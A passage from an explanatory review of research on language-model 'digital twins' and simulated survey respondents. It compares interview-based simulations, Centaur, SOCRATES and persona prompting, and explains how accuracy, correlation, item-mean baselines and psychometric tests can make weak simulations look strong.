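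Gradient-boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method that combines many small yes-or-no rules, also did well, reaching 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers. Like the fine-tuned model, they had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. A prompted language model may therefore add little to a conventional prediction if a thousand people have already answered a question. Unlike the trees, though, it can attempt a question that nobody has answered yet.

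Richer inputs also improved predictions of personality. Participants completed a questionnaire that measures five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. The correlation between simulated and real trait scores was 0.73 with demographic facts, 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with the combined input, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the questionnaire themselves. These correlations are calculated across each person's five scores, so a program that only reproduces a typical profile can still achieve some correlation. The average error, which is more informative, was 0.65 on a scale from 1 to 5 with demographic facts, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone, and 0.47 with the combined input.

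In the economic games, the agents' predictions were about as accurate as predicting the sample average for everyone. Participants made choices that could earn them real money, such as how to split $5 with another participant or whether to cooperate with a partner who might not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.29 with the combined input, and 0.28 for the sample average. Using participants' own choices from one session to predict their choices in the other gave an error of 0.21. Fine-tuning lowered the model's error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

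The study also tested whether twins were less accurate for some groups than for others. With demographic facts, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. The combined input reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered on the retest. Interviews, however, widened the racial gap in accuracy from 1.8 to 3.6 points, about as large as the racial gap in people's own consistency.

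Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

### From interview to answer

Park and colleagues identify two ways an interview can lead a model to a correct survey answer. The first is retrieval, where the answer is already in the transcript, often in reply to a question about something else. A participant who says in the health section that she is too ill to work has also answered a question about employment. The second is inference, where the model has to combine the transcript with general knowledge. A full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, even if he never says so in the interview.

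The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and label whether each one stated or implied the answer to each survey question. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. The combined share was 70% for questions about facts and behaviour, but 26% for political attitudes. For the economic games, no transcript stated how the participant would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. This fits the finding that interviews did not improve predictions for the games.

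Retrieval and inference do not explain all of the advantage of interview-based simulations. These were still 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. The labelling may have missed weak hints that add up, or some other mechanism may be involved.

These labels show what information was available to the model, which is weaker evidence than showing what it used. Park and colleagues also removed questions from the scoring, starting with those that the transcripts were most likely to answer. The accuracy of the interview-based simulations fell, while that of the others did not. This suggests that, across the whole sample, the interview-based simulations retrieved answers from the transcripts. To show that a single answer was retrieved, researchers would need a deletion test like the one on Ruth's hunting story.

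They did make some cruder deletions. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserves about three quarters of the gain over demographic facts. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary gave 68.7%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the interview's content, and little from the participant's way of speaking. A much shorter interview might do nearly as well, though a random fifth of a two-hour conversation is not equivalent to a 24-minute one.

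### Distortions in the whole sample

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions of the sample as a whole, known from earlier research, and calculated how far the combined input closed the gap between the demographic simulations and real people. For example, simulated answers had 70% of the human spread with demographic facts and 87% with the combined input, which closed 17 of the 30 missing percentage points, or 57% of the gap.

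| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation along one main dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
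| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality (pull towards the choice that earns most) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Simulated people are too consistent on all three measures of correlation and dimension. A real conservative may favour stricter gun laws or distrust the army, but a simulated one tends to hold the full set of conservative views. Giving the model interviews and survey answers makes such mixtures more common, though still less common than among real people. This closed a median of 53.5% of the gap. The fine-tuned model closed a median of 69.3%, but only 28% when given only demographic facts. Neither approach reduced hyper-rationality, although fine-tuning changed the error into excessive generosity.

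The exaggerated effects come from five published experiments that both the participants and their simulations completed. Even with the combined input, the median simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the human one. A researcher who planned a study around an effect overestimated by that much would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed, because the number required to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

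The simulations ranked the five effects by size much as people's responses did, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments is a small sample. In one experiment, describing a stranger in a dehumanising way did not significantly change human participants' willingness to harm him for money. The demographic simulations produced a significant effect, and the survey-based ones produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. Simulations with the interview in the prompt showed no significant effect, matching the human result.

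### Models trained on human behaviour

A model can also be fine-tuned on a wide range of psychological experiments instead of one survey. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, which was trained this way on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all rewritten as plain text. The text for one experiment explains that the participant can choose between two slot machines, then lists each choice and the points it won.

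Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They kept its original weights fixed and added a small set of new ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training adjusted the new weights so that the model assigned more probability to the choices people had made. The rest of the text served only as context, so the model did not learn to write instructions.

They then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. The score was the average negative log-likelihood,

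$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised models from cognitive science 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

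It also did better than Llama on tasks outside its training data. One task replaced the spaceships in a familiar experiment's story with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option game, and another involved logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

Centaur adapts to a person mainly through that person's earlier choices in the same experiment, because Psych-101 contains little about who the participants are. It might predict Ruth's twentieth choice of slot machine from her first nineteen, but not her views on gun permits, so it is not a digital twin in the same sense as hers.

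Critics have mostly disputed that such predictions amount to a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. It also produced reaction times of one millisecond when they prompted it to, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report from Science (2025). Both results suggest that Centaur stops behaving like people outside its training data.

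The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* reports a critique from Zhejiang University, which argues that Centaur probably learned patterns in the answers without understanding what the tasks required. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because its method proposes no mechanism and could fit almost any behavioural data, including data not from humans. *Centaur: A model without a theory* agrees that a theory is missing but calls Psych-101 a valuable resource.

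The original article's tests on new tasks count against the idea that Centaur merely memorised its training data, although they don't rule out learned patterns that carry over from one game to another. Binz and colleagues concede that turning the model into a theory is still the next step, but they give an example of how it could help. They started with a simple rule for how people choose between two products with expert ratings. By looking for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, they found that people sometimes side with the best expert against the majority. A revised rule that a person could read then predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

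That is a good use for a model that predicts without explaining, but it does not justify the article's broader claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment researchers can put into words. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that success in the tested settings gives no statistical guarantee about untested ones.

Later models use other kinds of human data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes SOCRATES, a model trained on 2.9 million individual responses from social-science experiments. In new studies, SOCRATES matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the model it started from. Imam's own model uses no interviews and learns from more than 12 million published results for population groups in about 40 European countries. It starts from a country's overall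 result and predicts how a group, such as women over 65, differs from it.

Imam's model got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time on familiar kinds of opinion surveys, compared with 77% for a statistical model. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well as Imam's model on these surveys and were more accurate on new questions. Imam founded the company that sells the model and has not released its training data, so others cannot reproduce the results exactly. The approach protects privacy, but it treats Ruth only as a member of her groups.

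### When the persona determines too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, examined whether simulated people who share a profile disagree with one another, as real people do. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes, including country and personal values, of one participant in the European Social Survey. Playing these respondents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions that the real participants had also answered.

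For any one question, a person's answer splits into two parts:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's profile, $f(x_i)$ is the average answer of real people with that profile, and $e_i$ is everything about the individual that the profile leaves out. Among the real respondents, the profile accounted for only 19.2% of the variation in answers. In the simulations, the variation due to the profile was 2.4 to 3.2 times as large. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the simulated answer far more than the same facts determine a real person's.

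The simulated answers correlated with the average for the profile at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, while the real individuals' answers correlated with it at only 0.44. The simulated answers correlated with those of the matched individual at just 0.28 and 0.26. The persona limits how high these last two correlations can be. If the profile explains 19.2% of the variation, even a program that computed $f$ exactly would correlate with individuals at only $\sqrt{0.192}\approx 0.44$. Much of the failure therefore comes from how little the persona contains, which a better model could not fix.

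Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third among people. The persona attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most. When Suchecki and Florès removed that attribute from the prompt, the second most important one took its place in 13 of the 15 questions. They compare the models to a judge who applies a simple rule to a few cues, but say this describes the pattern of answers, not the computation inside the model.

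Running the model repeatedly does not reproduce the differences between individuals. Repeated answers to the same prompt varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people with the same profile. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model chose the same option in all 200 calls. When the prompt asked for the distribution instead, the model correctly gave 70% for one option and 30% for the other.

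Suchecki and Florès conclude that such respondents are unsuitable as individual twins, and warn that adding detail to a persona may make its answers more predictable without making them more like the person's. Results from Park and colleagues suggest that this depends on the kind of detail added. Their demographic simulations agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time, a pattern that a Columbia University study of digital twins had reported earlier. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the simulation of no particular person 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. Self-written personas also add detail, but their answers were still closer to the demographic stereotype than to the answers of the people who wrote them.

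## How a match between agent and person is measured

Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations chose the same survey answer as the real participant 72.8% of the time. To judge that figure, readers need to compare it with the score a program could get with no information about the participants. That score depends on the formula used to measure agreement, and the same simulation can look excellent under one formula and nearly useless under another.

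### Three people and two questions

Suppose three participants, Ruth, Omar and Lena, rate two statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree): that people should need a police permit to buy a gun, and that most politicians are honest. A simulation predicts all six ratings exactly, but someone then mixes up the files, so Ruth gets Omar's predictions, Omar gets Lena's and Lena gets Ruth's. Another program ignores the personas and predicts each statement's average rating for everyone.

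| Ratings of the two statements | Real answers | Shuffled predictions | Average for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 and 2 | 7 and 1 | 7 and 2 |
| Omar | 7 and 1 | 5 and 3 | 7 and 2 |
| Lena | 5 and 3 | 9 and 2 | 7 and 2 |
| Mean | 7 and 2 | 7 and 2 | 7 and 2 |

The shuffled predictions still average 7 and 2, so they have fidelity at the level of the item mean. They also have distributional fidelity, because the ratings are still 5, 7 and 9 for the first statement and 1, 2 and 3 for the second. They no longer have individual fidelity, because all six predictions are now wrong. The program that predicts averages has fidelity only at the level of the item mean.

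Researchers check item means by comparing the human and simulated averages for each question. To check distributions, they compare the shapes and often divide the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. Two groups of real people also differ by chance, so *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an evaluation of simulated survey respondents, recommends comparing the simulation with a second human sample of the same size. Individual fidelity is harder to check because a program can raise some scores by predicting the averages, even when those scores pair each prediction with the right person.

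### Accuracy and two correlations

A common score for individual predictions is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute deviation}}{\text{range}}$$

where the deviation is the distance between the predicted and the real answer, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. For a yes-or-no question this is simply the share of matching answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, used the formula for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions.

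In the example, the shuffled predictions are off by 2 points on average, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The averages are off by only 1 point and score 90%, although they don't distinguish Ruth from Lena. Even random guessing scores fairly high. On a fine-grained scale, it gets 50% when the real answer is at one end and 75% when it is in the middle, and in Twin-2K-500 it scored 59.17%.

A correlation across people within one question shows whether the simulation puts the right people high and low. If $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $j$ and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the prediction, then

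$$r_j=\frac{\sum_i (\hat{x}_{ij}-\bar{\hat{x}}_{j})(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{j})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{x}_{ij}-\bar{\hat{x}}_{j})^2\;\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{j})^2}}$$

where a bar marks the average over people. The shuffled predictions have a correlation of −0.5 on both questions. The averages have none, because a prediction that is the same for everybody cannot vary with anything.

A correlation across questions within one person, $r_i$, uses the same formula but sums over the questions and takes that person's own averages. It shows whether the simulation predicts which questions Ruth rates high and which she rates low. In the example it equals 1 for every person and every column. (With two questions it can only be 1 or −1, and everybody rated the first statement higher.)

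Longer questionnaires give less extreme values, but a program that ignores the person can still do well. Some statements are simply more popular than others, and a list of average answers captures this. If people's deviations from the averages are unrelated to the averages themselves, the list correlates with a typical person's answers at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)+\operatorname{Var}(d)}}$$

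where $\operatorname{Var}(m)$ is the variance of the item means and $\operatorname{Var}(d)$ the variance of the person's deviations from them. When the two are equal, the correlation is already 0.71.

The two correlations can differ widely for the same digital twins. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran six language models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than a random baseline could produce. The correlations across questions were medium to large, so a paper that reports only those can make weak twins look good.

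### Dividing by people's own consistency

Because people do not fully repeat their own answers, researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by test–retest agreement. For Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations this gives 72.8 / 79.5 = 91.6%, which seems close to perfect. But the same division turns the 59.3% scored by the commonest answer into 74.6%. An alternative is to measure how much of the gap between the commonest answer and the retest a simulation closes:

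$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-59.3}{79.5-59.3}$$

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Divided by the retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 74.6% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76.0% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 91.6% | 67% |

The demographic simulations look three quarters as good as the people themselves by one calculation and almost worthless by the other. The second is more informative for judging whether the persona helped. Its zero point requires the most common answers, which can come from a different study. Park and colleagues also took them from the public 2022 General Social Survey and scored 56.3% on the 132 questions for which this was possible.

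The choice of score also explains a disagreement about the Twin-2K-500 twins. Toubia and colleagues reported a promising accuracy of 71.72%, about 88% of the participants' retest accuracy. A later Columbia study used the same twins in new experiments and found that they distinguished people poorly, with an average correlation of about 0.2 within a question. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first calculation and added the item mean as a baseline. The item mean reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

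Researchers can also adjust correlations for inconsistency. Spearman's correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two sides' reliabilities, which here are the participants' retest correlation and the simulation's agreement with itself when run again. On questions with ordered answers, it raised the correlation for Park and colleagues' combined simulations from 0.64 to 0.74. The participants' retest correlation of 0.76 is fairly compared with the uncorrected 0.64, not with 0.74, because a corrected correlation can go up to 1.

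### What an answer is made of

Few studies test whether a simulation distinguishes one person from another. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people, including 52 empirical papers that supported their use. Of those 52, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported the item mean as a baseline. The review doesn't cover the whole field, and its coding is strict, since it counts a study with only one scored answer per person as a test of averages. One of the six was the 2024 version of the interview study, and its 2026 revision reports the most-common-answer baseline.

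Ahn and colleagues then split the deviation from the item mean into smaller parts. In simplified form, person $i$'s answer to question $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$x_{ijt} = m_j + p_i + q_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $m_j$ is the item mean. The person signal $p_i$ is a lasting tendency to answer higher or lower than others on all questions. The person-by-item signal $q_{ij}$ is a lasting tendency specific to this person on this question. The rest, $e_{ijt}$, is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. If the average rating of gun permits is 7, Ruth's 9 might consist of 7, plus 0.5 because she rates most statements generously, plus 1.2 because she feels strongly about guns, plus 0.3 of noise.

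Separating lasting signal from noise requires asking the same people the same questions twice. Twin-2K-500 did this, with a median of about four weeks between the two occasions. For 49 questions with ordered scales, stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations and noise the other 38.8%. The stable share consisted of 54.8 points of person-by-item signal, which is how a person responds to particular questions, and 6.4 points of person signal, which is their general manner of answering. A persona that perfectly captured a person's general manner of answering, but nothing else, would therefore miss most of what is stable about them.

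To score a simulation on the deviations, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the predictions and the answers, pool all the pairs and square the correlation. The result is the share of the deviations that the predictions explain, which cannot exceed 61.2% if the noise is unpredictable. Earlier answers, such as Ruth's, also contain noise. They correlate with later answers at 0.612, so they explain only about 37% of the deviations ($0.612^2$).

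The simulations explained far less. Each row below uses predictions from the original study's simulation, and the item mean averages only other participants' answers. The accuracy formulas differ slightly between datasets, so the two accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
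| Columbia study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social-science experiments | SOCRATES | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean beat the model in all four datasets, which is why Ahn and colleagues call such simulations item-mean surrogates. The personas still had some effect. When the researchers reassigned the Columbia predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the explained share never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.4% for the correct pairing. The share also rose with more detailed personas, from 0.1% with no persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the participants' full survey records.

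The item mean is an unfair baseline for deciding which method a researcher should use for a new question. It is calculated from other people's answers to the question being tested, which the language model never received, and it can't be calculated for a question nobody has answered. A separate team that studied digital personas left such baselines out for this reason. Even so, 75.8% accuracy doesn't show knowledge of individuals, since a program with no such knowledge scored 76.9%.

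Another reason for doubt is that most of the models tested are now old. Newer models did no better on the Columbia data, where GPT-5 explained 2.2% of the deviations and Gemini 3 Pro explained 2.8%. But in Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5, with interviews and survey answers in the prompt, did 13.5 points better than guessing the most common answer.

The kind of question asked may explain much of this difference. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about participants' own support for policies. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered 0.4%, although people's answers to both sets contained similar amounts of person-by-item signal. The General Social Survey also asks about political and social attitudes, while much of Twin-2K-500's test material consists of judgement problems from behavioural economics.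 Park and colleagues' simulations likewise failed to beat the average in economic games. A persona seems to help most when its contents are relevant to the question, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

### What a regression finds in the same records

A low score could mean that the personas lack the necessary information or that the model fails to use it. Ahn and colleagues investigated this with ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the entries in a person's record. A penalty on large weights keeps it from relying on chance patterns. They fitted a separate formula for each question, using the records and answers of four fifths of the participants, and tested it on the rest.

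The regression explained 9.0% of the deviations in the Columbia study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, while the language models explained 4.4% and 5.3%. So the records hold two to three times as much usable information about individuals as the models extracted. They may hold more, because the regression only adds up weighted entries and a more flexible method might find other patterns.

The regression had learned from many other participants how, for example, an anxious temperament goes with answers to one particular gamble, while the language model had to work out the connection from general knowledge. The comparison therefore does not show that a language model is worse than a regression at using a record. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same answers to learn from. Park and colleagues came closer to this when they compared their fine-tuned model with decision trees. The language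 model scored slightly higher, but it also had the interviews.

The regression also leaves most of the stable signal unexplained, and some of the remainder may depend on facts that no general questionnaire collects. In Twin-2K-500, a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, while the language model recovered about 10%. This shows that the signal is real and measurable, but earlier answers can be used this way only for questions the person has already answered.

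### Fine-tuning and the spread of answers

Fine-tuning can bring the spread of simulated answers closer to the human spread while making the predictions for individuals less accurate. In the Columbia study, the untuned model's answers had a median of 63% of the human spread, and fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers raised this to 93%. In the same predictions, the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, it fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. The correlation between simulated and human item means also fell, from 0.77 to 0.59 in the Columbia study and from 0.70 to 0.29 in Twin-2K-500.

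The Columbia fine-tuning would look like a success if only the spread were measured. Some of the damage may be specific to that model, whose developers reported that it followed instructions less well after training. But SOCRATES, the model trained on social-science experiments, has a related problem. One version explained 7.6% of the deviations in the 170 studies used for its training but 0.7% in 40 new ones. An untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.5% in the first set and 1.8% in the second.

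These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose model became more accurate after fine-tuning. They trained and tested it on the same questions, but with different people. The Columbia model and SOCRATES were tested on new questions, so their training on the old ones helped less. This explanation may not apply to Twin-2K-500, where the developers published little about how they trained the model.

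### Whether relations among traits survive

Psychologists are often more interested in a trait, such as extraversion, than in a single answer, and they measure it by combining answers to several questions. A low average error on a trait can be as misleading as high accuracy on a survey. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to four models and had each model take a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote the posts. The researchers compared the results with answers produced without any posts and with random draws from the population's scores. They also calculated the error separately for people with low, middling and high scores.

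The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait, and often predicted central values for people at the extremes. A program that always predicts the middle would show the same pattern and still have a low average error, because most people are near the middle. When the prompt contained the person's actual trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Its difficulty therefore seems to come partly from inferring the person's traits from the posts, not only from filling in the questionnaire.

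Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, adds a test of whether twins reproduce the relations between people's characteristics. If anxious people tend to be less satisfied with life, anxious twins should be less satisfied too, and to a similar degree. Zhang and Ma call this pattern of relations the nomothetic span. In their study of the five main personality traits, twins reproduced it best when the prompt contained a participant's full record. A selection of entries related to the traits worked nearly as well, and demographic facts worked much worse.

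Zhang and Ma also tested whether two questionnaires measure the same thing in people and twins. They first checked whether the questions fall into the same five groups, and then whether each question contributes as strongly to its trait in twins as in people, a stricter condition known as metric invariance. Many of the twins passed the first check at least in part. On the first questionnaire, none passed the second check, and more than half of the questions contributed differently. On the other, fewer than half did. A sample of people and a sample of twins can therefore have the same average openness score even though the score means something different in each.

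*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) combines six such checks into one score for 37 models, using a work survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 out of 1. A Gaussian copula scored 0.82 without any language model. This statistical method copies each question's distribution and the correlations between questions from other respondents. Real answers from the 100 people the models simulated scored 0.89.

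The errors would affect a researcher's conclusions. The employee survey tested whether one trait influences another through a third, such as whether attitudes to change affect work performance through engagement. The simulated data showed statistically significant effects on four of seven such paths for which the human data showed none. The survey's sample was small and came from one country, but simulated data also overstate relationships in larger comparisons. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that correlations between pairs of answers, mostly from opinion surveys, were stronger in simulated data than in human data in 98.2% of 738 comparisons. When a model answers several questions in one run, its earlier answers become part of the text that shapes the later ones, which may make the answers too strongly correlated.

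Real people's answers to different questions are correlated partly because of differences among people that no profile records. *Probable but Not Valid* points out that a simulated respondent can reproduce these correlations only by inventing such differences. For instance, Ruth's twin might acquire a distrust of institutions that affects its answers about the police, the courts and the press. That could make the sample's correlations more realistic even if Ruth herself trusts all three.

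## How simulated respondents differ from real ones

Random errors make a simulation imprecise, but errors that lean in one direction can mislead a researcher about what people think. In the Columbia University study *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) looked for this second kind of error. They invited members of the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 new studies and compared the answers of 1,784 people with those of their digital twins.

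The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news story or apply for a job. The researchers preregistered these outcomes, publicly recording what they would measure before they collected any answers. GPT-4.1 simulated each person. Its prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, mostly about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, followed by the questions from the survey the person had just completed. For comparison, the model also answered with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information.

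| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The third correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

Compared with demographic facts, the full record raised the correlation by about a third but did not make the twins significantly more accurate. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen, using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. When the twins were actually tested on this question,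 the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins like these might help a company predict which customers will like a product more than others, but not how much any of them will like it.

The twins are also poor at estimating averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average. By the researchers' rough calculation, that is about the error to expect from asking ten real people.

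### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five. This analysis was exploratory, since they had preregistered no hypotheses about what errors the twins would make.

The twins were too much alike, which the paper calls insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Giving the model a person's full record moved the twin's answers away from those the model gave with no personal information, by an average of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the twins' answers were still closer to those generic answers than to the real people's, which were an average of 0.252 away.

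Much of that movement followed demographics. Twins given the full record were just 0.132 away from twins given only the demographic facts, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of stereotyping. Some closeness is unavoidable, because the full record includes the same 14 facts and the same model produced both answers. The rest of the record added almost nothing to accuracy, which is stronger evidence of stereotyping.

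The twins were also more accurate for some people than for others. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from the participant's demographics. It predicted higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A firm that tested an idea on these twins would therefore get a more accurate picture of graduates than of people who left school early.

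The fourth distortion is ideological bias. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Peng and colleagues call these leanings "pro-human" and "pro-technology". The labels are loose, and the twins also marked ideas down for coming from humans.

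The last distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to have perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes that one more popular. The human participants did show it. (The paper also lists the twins' failure to show a related bias, the compromise effect, but its appendix reports that the people didn't show that one either.)

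The twins were not hyper-rational in every experiment. People tend to stick with a preselected option. In a study of green energy plans, the human participants did so and the twins did not, but in a study of organ donation, only the twins did. The organ donation experiment is famous, so the model may have reproduced the published finding from its training data. Such reversals are hard to predict. When 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, predicted the results of five of the experiments, the real effect on humans fell within the margin of error of their predictions in all five, but the effect on twins did so in only two.

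### Why the interview study found something different

Park and colleagues applied the same five tests to their simulations of 1,052 Americans. The right-hand column below describes the simulations whose prompts included both interviews and survey answers.

| Distortion | Columbia twins | Interview and survey simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak individuation | Closer to the generic answer than to the person | Closer to the person (73% agreement against 64%) |
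| Stereotyping | Closer to the demographic twin than to the person | Slightly closer to the person (73% against 69%) |
| Uneven representation | More accurate for educated and richer people | Gaps by education and income no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | Pro-human and pro-technology | Almost no partisan lean, but somewhat too trusting of other people |
| Hyper-rationality | Too knowledgeable, no attraction effect | No improvement over demographic facts in economic games |

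Stereotyping reversed only when the prompt combined the interview with the survey answers. With either source alone, the simulations still agreed slightly more often with the demographic prediction (72%) than with the person (69%). When Park and colleagues counted only the answers that participants gave both times, simulations using either source alone also agreed more often with the person, by 1.5 percentage points.

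The last row of the table compares two different things. Peng and colleagues tested knowledge and biases in judgement, while Park and colleagues measured how far choices in games leaned towards the option that earns the most money. Even in the games, "rational" does not quite describe the simulations. In one game, a player could send money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled it, and the stranger could return some. Strangers returned 47% on average, so sending everything would have earned the most. People sent 68% of their money, while the simulations sent only 52%, which was less profitable. The model sent 50% when it had no information about a person, so the simulations seem to have stayed near that default rather than calculated what would earn the most.

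The interview study's newer model explains little of the disagreement on the first two distortions. In that study, simulations based on interviews and survey answers together outperformed those based on demographic facts by 12.4 points with Claude Opus 5.5 and by 12.1 points with GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 used for the Columbia twins. The GPT-4o prompts also included notes that the model had written about each participant. Neither newer models nor Centaur improved the Columbia twins.

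The choice of correlation explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Peng and colleagues report correlations across people, while Park and colleagues' headline figures for personality and economic games are correlations within a person. Park and colleagues' appendix gives both kinds. For interview-based simulations, the personality correlation falls from 0.83 within a person to 0.56 across people, and the correlation for games falls from 0.48 to 0.11. When measured across people, which is the stricter calculation, the interview-based simulations predicted economic choices less well than the Columbia twins predicted outcomes on average.

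On the General Social Survey, however, a real difference remains. The combined simulations' answers correlated with people's at 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. These are latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the underlying attitudes would correlate if people could answer on a continuous scale, and they are higher than ordinary correlations. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a latent correlation of 0.76 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.55, which is still more than twice the Columbia average.

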